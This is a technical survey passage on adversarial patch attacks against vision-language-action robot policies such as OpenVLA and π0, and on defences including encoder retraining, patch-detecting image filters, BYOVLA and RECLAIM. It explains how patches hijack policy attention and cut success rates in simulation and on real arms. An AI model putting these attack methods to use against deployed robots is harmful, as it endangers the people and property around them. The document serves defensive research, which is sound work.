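Most of these attacks use recordings of complete rollouts. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the attacker only the first 10 to 40 frames, while LIBERO rollouts can last from 220 steps on the Spatial suite to 520 on the Long suite. The attacker places the patch where the model's attention for the instruction's words is strongest in the last frame seen. The patch's pattern draws the attention for nouns such as "bowl" away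 from the right objects and steers the arm onto a sharply curved path.

When the attacker had seen 30 frames, OpenVLA's average success rate was 19% under this attack, compared with 41% under UADA with the same frames. With only 10 frames, the average under this attack was 41%, and 40 frames made the attack no more effective than 30. The attack also worked on Hume, a policy with a different architecture, which completed about 16% of rollouts when the attacker had 30 frames.

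These figures are hard to compare with others. With 10 frames, UADA produced failures in only 12% of rollouts on the Long suite, where OpenVLA normally fails almost half the time without a patch. The evaluation may therefore have counted only rollouts that the robot would otherwise have completed. It also had no control with a meaningless patch in the same position. Since the attack places the patch where it matters most to the policy, some of the damage may come from just covering an object.

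Restricting the attack to early frames is less realistic than it sounds, because the attacker still needs the policy's attention maps and enough access to optimize the pattern. Computing a patch also took about 50 seconds on a data-centre processor, while a 220-step rollout at OpenVLA's six actions a second lasts 37 seconds. The attack is therefore more plausible against a robot that repeats a task than against one performing it for the first time.

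### Trials on real robots

Physical trials have been few and small, but the attacks had large effects. Wang and colleagues ran the most extensive trials, using a printed patch designed from early frames. The 18 by 18 cm patch stood on a rigid support facing the overhead camera. In 50 trials per condition, it cut OpenVLA's success rate from 72% to 12% for putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58% to 8% for moving a toy tiger between bowls.

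*Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* reports a similar drop with a UPA patch. The robot, which also ran OpenVLA, put a toy duck into a bowl in 19 of 20 trials without the patch and in 5 of 20 with it. Neither experiment compared its patch with a meaningless print of the same size. Both drops are much larger than those noise causes in simulation, so clutter alone is unlikely to explain them. However, these trials cannot show how much of each drop is due to the optimized pattern.

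There is less evidence for transfer between policies on real robots. The trials in *When Robots Obey the Patch* covered three tasks with three attempts at each, and the robot failed every time, wherever the patch was. For the textured sphere, Yang and colleagues report a "sim-to-real transfer rate" of 81% to 82% on a two-armed robot.

### Why the patches look like robot arms

Optimized patches often contain shapes that resemble a robot arm's joints or gripper, although most of the objectives are not designed to produce them. According to Fu and colleagues, the group that first attacked OpenVLA attributed the resemblance to a bias the model learns from the limited range of camera views in robot data.

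Xu and colleagues propose, more specifically, that the encoder overfits to the arm's appearance because robot datasets are small compared with internet data and most of their images come from a fixed camera that always shows the arm. In their tests, patches made on OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT looked more like an arm than those made on π0, which was trained with wrist-camera images from the start and was also the most robust of the three. EDPA produces arm-like patterns without using the actions or the backbone, so the encoder alone must be enough to produce the resemblance, which supports their view.

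Fu and colleagues argue instead that a policy has to find its own arm before it can plan a movement, so a patch that looks like an arm gives it a false starting point and makes every later movement wrong. They point out that OpenVLA attends to both the arm and the target object in clean images, and that their attack loses most of its ability to transfer when it no longer suppresses the real arm. Results with the plain picture of an arm are mixed. It lowered OpenVLA's success rate by 18 points more than noise did, but had little effect on UniVLA and almost none on CronusVLA.

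*When Robots Obey the Patch* treats a patch's resemblance to a robot arm as a flaw in the attack. It argues that UADA transfers poorly because it overfits to the robot in its training images, and that UPA-RFAS transfers better because its patches do not imitate objects. But the encoder may still represent a patch as a robot arm even if it does not look like one to a person. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency* checked this by measuring whether each image square's embedding was closer to typical embeddings of the robot or of the background. UADA patches were closer to the robot, and UPA-RFAS had a similar effect.

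The same study pasted a second robot arm into the image without optimizing it. OpenVLA's average success rate fell from 68% to 4%, and π0's from 92% to 45%. Confusion about where the robot is can therefore be enough to cause failure, at least in these two policies. UADA also seems to depend on this confusion, because it did little more damage than noise when it had to leave the real arm's embeddings intact.

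The explanations by Xu and by Fu and colleagues are compatible. If a policy needs its arm's position, training the encoder together with the policy will make the encoder sensitive to arms, and a narrow set of camera views will make this worse. Fu and colleagues' explanation also predicts that if the policy mistakes the patch for its arm, moving the patch should shift the robot's path in a predictable direction. Success rates can't be used to test this because they don't record the direction of the robot's errors.

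## Retraining the visual encoder

EDPA works through the visual encoder, and Xu and colleagues retrain only that part. Their defence is the simplest form of embedding matching.

### Embedding matching step by step

Training starts from a copy of the original encoder and repeats four steps:

1. Take a batch of robot images with their instructions.
2. Every 1,000 iterations, discard the current patch and start again from random noise.
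3. Improve the patch by one step of the EDPA attack.
4. Paste the patch into the images and adjust the encoder to lower its loss.

The encoder thus trains on every intermediate version of a patch, from near-noise to a working attack. The resets keep it from specializing in one pattern. Over 50,000 iterations, it trains on 50 patches that each started from different noise. But each patch is optimized for at most 1,000 steps, while Xu and colleagues ran the EDPA attack itself for up to 50,000.

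The loss has two terms. Let *E*₀ be the original encoder, which stays fixed, *E*ᵥ the encoder in training, *v* a clean image and *v*′ the same image with the patch. Training minimizes the average of

α‖*E*ᵥ(*v*) − *E*₀(*v*)‖² + (1 − α)‖*E*ᵥ(*v*′) − *E*₀(*v*)‖².

The first term keeps the embeddings of clean images close to those of the original encoder, which the backbone already works with. It starts at zero, because the two encoders are initially identical, and grows only if training moves the new encoder away from the original. The second term pulls the embeddings of the patched image towards those of the clean image. With α = 1, training would leave the encoder unchanged, and with α = 0, nothing would directly protect its performance on clean images. Xu and colleagues weight the two terms equally, with α = 0.5.

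Both terms use the original encoder's clean embeddings as their target. This fixed target prevents the new encoder from minimising the loss by giving the same output for every image, which it could do if the loss only measured the difference between its outputs for *v* and *v*′.

The target has a drawback when the patch covers something important, such as the bowl. The loss still trains the encoder to produce the embeddings of a visible bowl, so the encoder has to infer what is behind the patch. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that such cases could harm the encoder. Their recorded images do not include the object positions they would need to avoid covering objects.

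### Earlier work on CLIP

Researchers retrained visual encoders to resist attacks before applying the idea to robots. Mao and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models*, introduced TeCoA, which trains CLIP on slightly altered images so that each still matches the text of its label. Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, introduced FARE, which needs no labels. FARE finds the small change to an image that moves its embedding furthest, then trains the encoder to keep the altered image's embedding close to the one the original encoder gave the unaltered image. Vision-language models such as LLaVA could use the new encoder without being retrained themselves.

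FARE's loss has the same form as the second term above. It needs no separate term for clean images because it also allows the image to stay unchanged, whereas a patched image always differs from the clean one. *Double Visual Defense* (2025) later used adversarial training to train the encoder from the start, and again when training the vision-language model.

These encoders were trained to resist faint changes spread over the whole image, so their results are weak evidence of how well they would resist a bright square that replaces 5% of it. Their embeddings also would not fit OpenVLA's backbone.

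### Results on OpenVLA

Xu and colleagues tested their defence on OpenVLA in the same simulated set-up they had used for their attack. The table gives success rates in per cent, before and after retraining the encoder.

| Suite | No patch | Random noise | EDPA | UADA | UPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 85.9 → 82.1 | 65.2 → 80.6 | 0.0 → 60.6 | 1.1 → 34.6 | 0.9 → 53.4 |
| Object | 88.0 → 82.7 | 60.8 → 84.0 | 0.0 → 41.4 | 7.5 → 41.2 | 7.9 → 56.1 |
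| Goal | 73.1 → 77.2 | 62.1 → 77.0 | 0.0 → 26.1 | 1.4 → 8.4 | 1.1 → 31.7 |
| Long | 51.9 → 51.0 | 25.1 → 49.8 | 0.0 → 8.8 | 0.4 → 2.6 | 0.4 → 13.3 |
| Average | 74.7 → 73.2 | 53.3 → 72.9 | 0.0 → 34.2 | 2.6 → 21.7 | 2.6 → 38.6 |

The average clean success rate fell by only about 1.5 points because a gain of 4.1 points on Goal partly offset losses of 3.8 on Spatial and 5.3 on Object. For a team that cares about one kind of task, the result for that kind is more useful than the average.

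Embedding matching removed nearly all of OpenVLA's sensitivity to random noise, so the retrained policy did about as well with a noise patch as with no patch. The retraining was much less effective against optimized patches. Under EDPA, the policy recovered to a little under half of its clean success rate, and on Long it still failed in more than 90% of rollouts.

Task length cannot fully explain the differences in success rate, even though longer tasks give errors more time to accumulate. Under EDPA, the success rate was 74% of the clean rate on Spatial but only 34% on Goal, although the step limits in *RECLAIM* are not very different (220 for Spatial and 300 for Goal). One possible reason is that all the Goal tasks share the same objects and layout, so the robot can tell what to do only from the instruction. The loss compares images only with other images, so it does not measure whether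 the embeddings still match the words.

The encoder had not seen UADA or UPA patches in training, but it did slightly better under UPA than under EDPA, so it learned more than how to recognize EDPA's patterns. UADA remained much more harmful. Xu and colleagues do not say whether they made new test patches for the retrained encoder or reused those made for the original one, which would be easier to resist.

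### Training the attention as well

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Structure-Aware Robust Fine-Tuning*, argue that matching all embeddings equally is the wrong target for a robot, because its success may depend on a few image squares that show the gripper and the object. They propose to stabilize which parts of the image the policy attends to when it chooses an action.

To demonstrate the problem, the paper introduces a patch attack called attention-guided semantic disruption (AGSD). Like EDPA, it changes the image's embeddings and their match with the instruction. It also favours patterns that draw the attention of the tokens that produce the action. The optimization applies random rotations, shifts, and changes of scale and lighting, so the patch should work in print and from different angles. OpenVLA-OFT's average success rate was 2% under AGSD, compared with 35% under EDPA, and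 π0's was 37%, compared with 54%.

The defence, structure-aware robust fine-tuning (SARF), uses two copies of the policy. The teacher is the original policy and receives the clean image. The student receives the patched image, and training changes only its encoder. Three losses compare the two copies.

The attention loss has the largest weight, 1.0. For each token that produces part of the action, the policy's attention over the image squares forms a probability distribution. The loss is the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the teacher's and the student's distributions, which is zero when they are identical. When the patch draws attention away from the cup, this loss rises even if most embeddings are nearly correct.

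The embedding loss, with weight 0.5, is 1 minus the average cosine similarity between the student's and the teacher's embeddings of the same square. It serves roughly the same purpose as embedding matching, but compares only the vectors' directions, not their lengths.

The geometry loss, with weight 0.3, compares relations between squares. It penalizes the squared difference between the teacher's and the student's values of *G*ᵢⱼ, the cosine between the embeddings of squares *i* and *j*. Each pair counts in proportion to (*m*ᵢ*m*ⱼ)², where *m*ᵢ is the most attention that any word of the instruction gives to square *i* in the clean image. For two squares with attention 0.5 and 0.4, the weight is 0.04. For two background squares with 0.05 each, it is about 0.000006, so the pair has almost no effect on the loss.

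Zhang and colleagues retrained the encoder without one loss at a time and tested the results on the Spatial suite.

| Losses used | No patch | Random noise | AGSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 85.6% | 85.0% | 83.0% |
| Without attention | 85.8% | 55.4% | 12.5% |
| Without geometry | 86.0% | 78.5% | 64.2% |
| Without embeddings | 68.4% | 65.1% | 62.8% |
| Attention only | 65.3% | 58.9% | 45.6% |

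The attention loss accounts for most of the protection, and the embedding loss for most of the clean performance. This supports the argument for training attention directly. However, without the attention loss, the policy did worse with random noise than the undefended policy, which scored 64.2%. The encoder that Xu and colleagues trained, also without an attention loss, scored 80.6% on the same suite. The two embedding losses differ, but it is unclear why one would remove the sensitivity to noise and the other increase it.

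SARF is also less general than embedding matching because it needs more access to the model. Xu and colleagues can retrain an encoder without the backbone. SARF leaves the backbone unchanged but has to run it to compute the attention loss and trace how each encoder change affects that loss. Zhang and colleagues chose OpenVLA because its attention from action tokens to image squares is easy to read. For policies that generate actions by flow matching, such as π0, developers would first have to find an equivalent to this attention.

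### VLAGuard and its shared data

*VLAGuard* (Yin and Zhang, 2026) adds a fourth loss to SARF. Yin and Zhang observed that once a patch has captured the policy's attention, the attention tends to stay there in later steps. Their attention-protective fine-tuning (APFT) therefore trains on windows of four consecutive frames. The new loss compares how the teacher's and the student's attention changes from one frame to the next, with more weight on the regions that matter to the teacher. The training patches come from the VASA attack, which combines AGSD's three objectives with a term that makes the pattern smoother and easier to print.

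The table compares the three defences on OpenVLA, with success rates averaged over the four LIBERO suites. The last row uses AGSD for the first two defences and VASA for APFT.

| Attack | Embedding matching | SARF | APFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 73% | 77% | 77% |
| Random noise | 73% | 75% | 76% |
| UADA | 22% | 73% | 75% |
| UPA | 39% | 74% | 75% |
| EDPA | 34% | 73% | 74% |
| AGSD or VASA | 3% | 71% | 74% |

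SARF and APFT kept the policy close to its clean success rate under every attack, including those that target the actions rather than the attention. For the last row, both groups re-optimized the patch against their own defence. Neither group mentions doing this for embedding matching, which apparently failed against patches made for the undefended policy.

However, APFT is not independent confirmation of SARF. Yin and Zhang, who wrote *VLAGuard*, both worked on SARF too, at the same laboratory and with the same grant. The papers also share data. The success rates of OpenVLA, OpenVLA-OFT and π0 under VASA are identical to those under AGSD in all twelve combinations of policy and suite, down to the error margins, although VASA has an additional objective and a wider range of scaling. Several results from the tests that removed one loss are also identical, but Zhang and colleagues present them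 as results for the Spatial suite, while Yin and Zhang present them as results for LIBERO as a whole, so at least one description must be wrong. The benefit of the new loss is small in any case, since removing it lowered the success rate under VASA from 74.1% to 71.4%.

The comparison with embedding matching needs similar care. Of the 24 average results that Zhang and colleagues give for it, 20 match those of Xu and colleagues to the first decimal, while most of the error margins differ. Independent runs would almost never agree so closely, so the 20 averages were probably copied. SARF and embedding matching may therefore have been tested against different patches with the same names. Only the four AGSD results are new evidence about embedding matching. The corresponding table in *VLAGuard* is even less reliable because several numbers are in the wrong place. For example, it gives embedding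 matching a failure rate of 54.0% under EDPA on Long, but that is SARF's result. Xu and colleagues measured 91.2% for embedding matching.

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill*, by the same group, suggests that SARF's lead under EDPA is smaller than the table implies. It reports that OpenVLA with embedding matching succeeded in 60.4% of rollouts on Goal and 27.6% on Long, more than twice the rates Xu and colleagues found. Compared with those figures, SARF's lead falls from 48 to 14 points on Goal and from 37 to 18 on Long. Its lead under AGSD stays at about 70 points on Goal and 42 on Long.

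### Other policies, tasks and robots

*Robustness as a Transferable Skill* extends the tests of embedding matching from OpenVLA to OpenVLA-OFT and π0. For each policy, the group retrained the encoder and tested it with EDPA patches made for the undefended policy. For OpenVLA-OFT, patches covered part of both cameras' views. The table gives success rates in per cent before and after retraining.

| Policy | Suite | No patch | EDPA |
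|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | Goal | 79.2 → 77.2 | 0.0 → 60.4 |
| OpenVLA | Long | 53.8 → 51.0 | 0.0 → 27.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Goal | 97.2 → 96.4 | 22.2 → 96.2 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | Long | 93.2 → 92.6 | 10.0 → 85.2 |
| π0 | Goal | 93.8 → 92.2 | 49.6 → 89.4 |
| π0 | Long | 81.0 → 78.6 | 32.8 → 72.6 |

Embedding matching worked better on the two newer policies than on OpenVLA. With OpenVLA-OFT on Goal, the attack had almost no effect after retraining. This confirms that developers can repeat the procedure on policies with different backbones and ways of producing actions.

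Within one family of policies, developers can also reuse some of the retraining by adding one encoder's parameter changes to another. With OpenVLA-OFT, adding the changes learned on the Spatial suite alone raised the success rate under EDPA from 22.2% to 87.2% on Goal and from 10.0% to 68.6% on Long. What the encoder learns about patches therefore carries over to tasks outside its training images.

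Combining the changes from two suites proved harder. The changes learned on Spatial and Object had a cosine similarity of only 0.09, so they pointed in almost unrelated directions, although each helped on the other suites. Their average was shorter than the mean length of the two, and it protected less well than the Spatial change alone. When the researchers scaled the average up to that mean length, the success rate reached 95.4% on Goal and 79.4% on Long, close to the results of retraining directly on those suites. Doubling the average instead lowered the success rate on Long to 54.4% under attack and 76.8% without an attack.

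Reuse does not help the encoder resist more kinds of attack. On OpenVLA, changes from embedding matching still gave almost no protection against AGSD. Combined changes from SARF gave success rates on Long of 44.0% under EDPA and 43.2% under AGSD. Protection against AGSD therefore depended on which defence produced the changes.

This group ran all three sets of trials, which used a PiPER tabletop arm with printed patches. The average success rates were as follows.

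| Patch | Tasks | No patch | No defence | Embedding matching | SARF or APFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EDPA | 4 | 68.0% | 20.3% | 48.5% | Not tested |
| AGSD | 3 | 72.0% | 23.0% | 40.7% | 65.0% (SARF) |
| VASA | 5 | 71.6% | 23.0% | 40.6% | 67.4% (APFT) |

These tests, with 100 trials for each task and condition, are far larger than the other physical tests of patches on VLAs. Embedding matching also did better against attention-based attacks in these tests than in the simulations, where it scored 3%. The printed patches may have been weaker, since even the undefended robot completed almost a quarter of its tasks. The AGSD and VASA trials probably overlap, because the cube-stacking task has the same success rates in both for the clean, undefended and embedding-matching conditions.

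### Attacks and conditions that remain untested

AGSD gives the clearest evidence that protection can be limited to patches similar to those used in training. It is as local as EDPA, covers about the same area and has two of the same objectives, yet embedding matching hardly helps against it in simulation. A low average embedding error can still include a few large errors, which an attack on attention can exploit. The patches the encoder saw in training don't fully explain the difference, because SARF without its attention loss also collapsed under AGSD. The full version's success against UADA, UPA and EDPA suggests that training the attention protects more broadly.

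It is uncertain how much more broadly a retrained encoder protects, because all these attacks are flat patches of similar size. In the simulated tests by Xu and by Zhang and colleagues, the patches covered about 5% of the image. Yin and Zhang varied the size from 0 to 8%, but only against the undefended policy, which already failed in 70% to 80% of rollouts when the patch covered 2%. None of these studies tested a retrained encoder on textured objects.

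They also left out the two attacks designed to transfer between policies, UPA-RFAS and VLA-Hijack, and the picture of a second robot arm pasted into the image in *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models against Transferable Attacks via Visual-Proprioceptive Consistency*. The second arm may be the hardest case for a retrained encoder. The encoder can learn to discount an optimized patch because it looks unlike anything in a normal scene, but a second arm looks exactly like what the encoder has to represent accurately, and training it to ignore one arm could make it ignore the real one. *Defending Vision-Language-Action Models* similarly argues that SARF may be limited against new attacks and on other architectures because it relies on attacked training images and on one model's attention. The paper does not test this, and SARF's simulated results so far are all on OpenVLA.

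Retraining could also have a drawback that clean success rates on LIBERO do not show. Both kinds of defence keep the encoder's output close to the original encoder's on the training images, and the clean tests use similar scenes. Yin and Zhang warn that retraining might make the policy worse in new surroundings or with unusually shaped objects, and leave the question to later work. They also found failures that no encoder can fix, such as those in which the arm completely hid the target from the camera.

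## Finding and removing the patch from the image

An image filter avoids retraining for each policy by removing the patch before the image reaches the encoder. Most filters score every part of the image for signs of a patch, mask the parts that score above a threshold, and then darken, blur or repaint the masked pixels. Researchers developed nearly all of these filters for image classifiers and object detectors, and have only recently tried a few on robots.

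### Clues in the pixels

Early patches looked like coloured noise, with sharp differences between neighbouring pixels. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (LGS; Naseer, Khan and Porikli, 2018) uses this property to suppress them. It measures how steeply the image changes at each pixel and scales the result to a value *g* between 0 and 1. It then divides the image into overlapping blocks of 15 by 15 pixels and sets *g* to zero in every block where the average *g* is low, so that the filter doesn't darken isolated edges. Finally, it multiplies each pixel by 1 − λ*g*, replacing negative factors with zero. With λ = 2.3, a pixel with *g* = 0.3 keeps 31% of its brightness, and any pixel with *g* above about 0.43 turns black.

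When a noise patch covered about 4% of the image, a standard classifier recognized 0.8% of the photographs in a large test set without LGS and 69.4% with it. On photographs without a patch, LGS lowered accuracy from 75.6% to 71.1% because it also darkens fine detail in the scene itself.

Later attackers used image generators to make patches that look like ordinary pictures, which are harder to find by their gradients. Tarchoun, Ben Khalifa and colleagues (2023), in *Jedi*, look for high entropy instead. The entropy of a small window is

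*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ,

where *p*ᵢ is the share of its pixels that have the value *i*. A window of one colour has an entropy of 0, and a window in which all 256 values are equally common has an entropy of 8. A patch has to pack a pattern that works on many images into a small area. In measurements by Tarchoun and colleagues, patches had at least about 30% more entropy on average than pieces of natural images, and a patch's entropy rose quickly towards that of random noise as the attacker optimized it.

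Jedi marks windows whose entropy is unusually high compared with clean images from the same setting, so users need those clean images. A small network then extends the marked spots to the shape of a whole patch, and an inpainting program fills that shape by continuing the surrounding colours inwards. Jedi located 87% to 93% of patches in three of its developers' tests, but only 39% of natural-looking patches in outdoor scenes, where the background also has high entropy. A cluttered kitchen table could cause the same problem.

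*PAD* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2024) combines two clues that should not depend on the patch's appearance. The first is that a patch is largely unrelated to its surroundings, as a sticker is to the wood grain of the table under it. PAD measures this with the mutual information between neighbouring windows of the image, which is the amount by which knowing one window reduces uncertainty about the other. The published formulas keep the windows with the highest mutual information, although the explanation calls for the lowest, so either the program inverts the map or this clue works differently from the description. The second clue is image quality. PAD recompresses the image and measures how much each pixel changes, because a pasted region with a different compression history changes by a different amount.

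PAD adds the two maps and keeps the highest-scoring fifth of the image. The segmentation model SAM outlines everything in the scene, and PAD paints an outlined region black if more than half of it lies in that fifth. On one person detector, 11 patches had reduced average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 96% to between 4% and 74%. PAD raised it to between 68% and 96%. The compression clue is weaker with printed patches, because the camera records the patch and the scene together. PAD may therefore perform worse on a real robot than in tests that paste the patch in digitally.

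Wang, Ni and colleagues, in *Adversarial Patch EXterminator* (2026), argue that small patches escape such filters because statistics computed over a whole image dilute their signal. Their filter, APEX, first runs an object detector with a low confidence threshold, for example 0.1 instead of 0.5. An attack that hides a person from the detector rarely pushes the score that low, so a box remains, and APEX searches inside it. It maps areas that stay conspicuous after blurring, as well as abrupt edges. SAM then refines the patch's outline, and an inpainting network fills in the area. The method assumes that the patch lies on or near an object of a known class. That is reasonable for attacks that hide people, but a patch on a bare part of the table can stop a VLA without touching any object.

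### Using a diffusion model to find and repaint the patch

Diffusion models generate images by removing noise in many steps. A program can purify an image by adding noise to it and having the model remove that noise, which works well against faint changes spread over every pixel. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) found in *DIFFender* that this method fails against patches, because noise strong enough to remove the patch also removes the scene.

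DIFFender finds the patch using the observation that, at a medium noise level, a diffusion model reconstructs most of the image consistently but reconstructs the patch differently each time. It adds noise to the image and has the model predict the clean version twice, once with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and once without a prompt. After three repetitions, it averages the differences between the paired predictions, applies a threshold and slightly enlarges the resulting mask. The same model then repaints the masked area. Each prediction takes only one denoising step, while repainting needs the full denoising process.

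Kang and colleagues tested DIFFender on 512 photographs that a classifier had recognized correctly. A standard patch attack reduced accuracy to zero, and DIFFender restored it to 88.3%, even though the attacker took the defence into account. A version that blanked the detected region instead of repainting it reached 84.0%, so locating the patch accounted for most of the recovery. On the same photographs without a patch, accuracy was 91.4% with repainting and 86.3% with blanking.

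DIFFender depends slightly more on the protected model than other pixel-based filters do. It replaces written prompts with vectors tuned on eight attacked images, and part of the tuning objective compares the classifier's internal features. The tuned prompts still worked on two other classifiers. Repainting could cause a robot a different problem, because the result only has to look plausible. If the patch hides the rim of a bowl, DIFFender might paint a convincing rim a centimetre from the real one.

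### Why a correct label does not guarantee a grasp

The usual scores for object detectors allow errors that would matter for a robot. A predicted box normally counts as correct if its overlap with the true box is at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. A box of the right size therefore still counts as correct if it is shifted sideways by a third of the object's width. For a cup 9 cm wide, that is 3 cm, which is enough for a gripper to miss the cup.

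These scores also don't show damage to the rest of the image. In *False Positives Matter* (2026), Jing, Wang and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on PAD, counted how often filters remove things that are not patches. Across three attacks, PAD removed a noticeable amount of the image outside the patch in 88% to 93% of pictures, and 57% to 62% of the pixels it marked lay outside the patch. Some of these pixels showed faces and shop windows. Yet PAD barely changed the detector's average precision at finding people in clean images, which was 97.0% with PAD and 97.1% without it. A filter could likewise erase the handle a robot was about to grasp. Jedi located no more than about 7% of the patches in this comparison, far fewer than in its developers' tests, which suggests that its performance depends heavily on its settings.

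The replacement filter in *False Positives Matter*, called SATED, uses a vision-language model to check whether each suspicious object belongs in the scene. With SATED, noticeable false alarms fell to 1–5% of images. For one natural-looking patch, using the same masks, a detector's average precision was 79.3% when the masked areas were filled with black and 92.6% when they were repainted. The tests covered detection and segmentation, but not robot control.

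*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) compared 11 defences on 94,000 images and concluded that earlier evaluations were inconsistent and incomplete, even for detectors. On a robot, a filter also has to work on hundreds of images in a row. If it misses the patch in a few frames, it may still score well on an image benchmark, but the rollout can fail.

### BYOVLA: editing only what affects the action

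Hancock and colleagues designed BYOVLA for ordinary clutter, but the idea it introduced, testing how the policy reacts before editing the image, is also useful against patches. At the start of a rollout, the vision-language model GPT-4o uses the first image and the instruction to list objects and backgrounds that are irrelevant to the task. A segmentation model then outlines them. BYOVLA blurs each irrelevant object in turn, runs the policy again and measures how far the planned movement changes. If the average change is at least 2 mm, an inpainting program removes the object. For backgrounds, BYOVLA adds noise instead of blur, uses a threshold of 1 mm and tries neutral colours until the change falls below that threshold.

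The tests used a real arm in a toy kitchen. Octo, a small robot policy, put a carrot on a plate in 67% of trials without clutter. Adding five stray objects lowered its success rate by 40%, and BYOVLA restored it to about the original level. On another task, OpenVLA succeeded in every trial without clutter. Clutter lowered its success rate by 40%, and BYOVLA recovered about half of that loss.

A variant of BYOVLA that removed every irrelevant object, whether or not the policy reacted to it, did not restore Octo's success rate. In one illustrated trial, BYOVLA removed a towel, an orange and a doughnut, and the robot succeeded. When the variant also removed a knife and a cup, the robot failed. Hancock and colleagues suggest that Octo had learned from cluttered scenes, so a completely tidied image was less familiar than a partly tidied one. Both versions helped OpenVLA, but the Octo result shows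 that removing irrelevant objects unnecessarily can worsen a robot's performance.

The BYOVLA tests used static scenes, and none of the stray objects was adversarial. BYOVLA could remove a patch only if GPT-4o first listed it as an irrelevant object, and in the OpenVLA tests GPT-4o often overlooked pot lids on the stove.

### One decision in RECLAIM

*RECLAIM* uses the policy's reaction to test for adversarial patches. It doesn't need an outside model to label the scene, but it reads more of the policy's internal activity. Suppose a robot is reaching for a bowl while a patch lies at the side of the table.

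RECLAIM first reads how much attention the visual encoder gives each image square. It keeps a running mean and standard deviation of this attention for every square, and the square's score is the mean divided by the standard deviation. Squares that get steady attention therefore score higher than squares that get it briefly.

The arm and gripper also hold attention steadily, for good reason. RECLAIM uses the joint angles and the camera's calibration to calculate where they should appear in the image. It then multiplies each square's score by *e*^(−*G*), where *G* runs from 0 if the arm covers none of the square to 1 if it covers all of it, so a fully covered square keeps 37% of its score. This could also help against a patch that the encoder mistakes for an arm, since the joint angles would not account for the attention the patch draws.

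RECLAIM groups touching high-scoring squares into boxes. It discards unsuitable boxes, such as those that overlap the robot too much, and keeps at most five. In the example, one box may contain the patch and another the bowl. RECLAIM then tries nine edits on each box, including grey filling, blurring, median filters and Telea inpainting, a fast method that extends the surrounding colours inwards. This produces up to 45 edited images, and the policy processes each one without moving the robot.

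For each edit, RECLAIM compares the attention on the box before (*m*₀) and after (*m*) and calculates the relative reduction *r* = (*m*₀ − *m*)/*m*₀. It also measures the policy's uncertainty about the next action, as the entropy of the probabilities it assigns to the possible action tokens. If the edit lowers this entropy by Δ*H*, its total score is

*J* = *r* + 0.3 × Δ*H* / (*s* + |Δ*H*|),

where *s* is a scale set on normal images. Suppose the patch held 20% of the attention and an edit leaves it with 4%. Then *r* = 0.8. If Δ*H* equals *s*, the second term adds 0.15, and *J* = 0.95. The second term always stays between −0.3 and 0.3, so the reduction in attention usually decides.

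Painting over the bowl would also reduce the attention on it. RECLAIM therefore accepts an edit only if a different type of edit to the same box produces nearly the same attention on the rest of the image. Presumably, attention returns to normal whichever edit removes the patch, whereas different ways of hiding the bowl disrupt the policy differently. The test is plausible but not conclusive, because two edits that hide the bowl could also produce similar attention.

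If any edits pass, RECLAIM applies the one with the highest *J*, though more drastic edits must pass a further check. Otherwise the policy receives the unchanged image. RECLAIM normally keeps the chosen edit for 20 control steps. At each step in between, it checks that the arm has not moved into the edited region and that the policy still produces valid actions, and drops the edit if either check fails. It also stores up to three recent regions for 120 steps and tests them again alongside new ones at the next full decision.

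### Recovery in rollouts

The main test ran a frozen OpenVLA on all 40 LIBERO tasks, with two starting states and three patch positions per task, for a total of 240 rollouts per patch condition. The 50×50-pixel patches covered only background at the start and stayed in the same place in the image. The table gives success rates. The first row comes from 80 rollouts without a patch, and the other rows come from rollouts with a UADA patch.

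| Condition | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch, no defence | 85.0% | 80.0% | 60.0% | 50.0% | 68.8% |
| UADA, no defence | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| UADA, PAD | 26.7% | 61.7% | 56.7% | 18.3% | 40.8% |
| UADA, APEX | Not tested | 41.7% | 53.3% | Not tested | |
| UADA, RECLAIM | 38.3% | 70.0% | 65.0% | 38.3% | 52.9% |

RECLAIM recovered 77% of the success that the attack had destroyed, and PAD recovered 59%. Their success rates differed by 12 points, which is about 2.7 standard errors if all rollouts are independent. The evidence is somewhat weaker than that, because each starting state appears three times. RECLAIM's lead was largest on Long, at 20 points. APEX was meant to improve on filters like PAD, but it did worse than PAD on both suites where they can be compared. APEX's reliance on objects near the patch could explain this, but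 so could repainting errors.

PAD was developed without robot images and used no information about the policy, so its result is better than its many false alarms suggest. However, its masks fitted the patch less well than RECLAIM's. The overlap between mask and patch, divided by the area they cover together, averaged 37.7% for PAD and 50.8% for RECLAIM. PAD changed 11.0% of the image and RECLAIM 6.9%, while the patch covered about 5%. PAD also took more than four times as long per action, even after the researchers sped it up.

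This experiment has better controls than most. The undefended robot succeeded in 69.6% of rollouts with the UADA patch's pixels shuffled and in 67.9% with a plain grey square instead. Both are close to the result without a patch, so the optimized pattern caused nearly all the damage. Pang and colleagues had found that a grey square lowered OpenVLA's success rate by about 20 points. The squares may have done so little harm here because the researchers kept them away from important objects. That placement also makes filtering easier, because the filter rarely has to reconstruct anything the robot needs.

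With the same settings, RECLAIM raised the success rate from 3.3% to 53.8% under EDPA, from 0% to 54.6% under UPA-RFAS and from 8.8% to 38.3% under UPA. The averages alone make the smaller gain under UPA hard to explain. Zhang and colleagues reported success rates of 73% to 74% for their retrained encoder, SARF, under UADA, UPA and EDPA. The experiments used different patches and placements, but RECLAIM's results give no reason to choose it if a team can retrain the encoder. RECLAIM also lowers the success rate somewhat without an attack, mainly on Long.

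### Which parts of RECLAIM matter

The researchers removed or simplified one part at a time and repeated the UADA test.

| Version | Success rate | Mask overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Full RECLAIM | 52.9% | 50.8% |
| No discount for the arm's position | 50.4% | 46.3% |
| Telea inpainting as the only edit | 47.9% | 49.4% |
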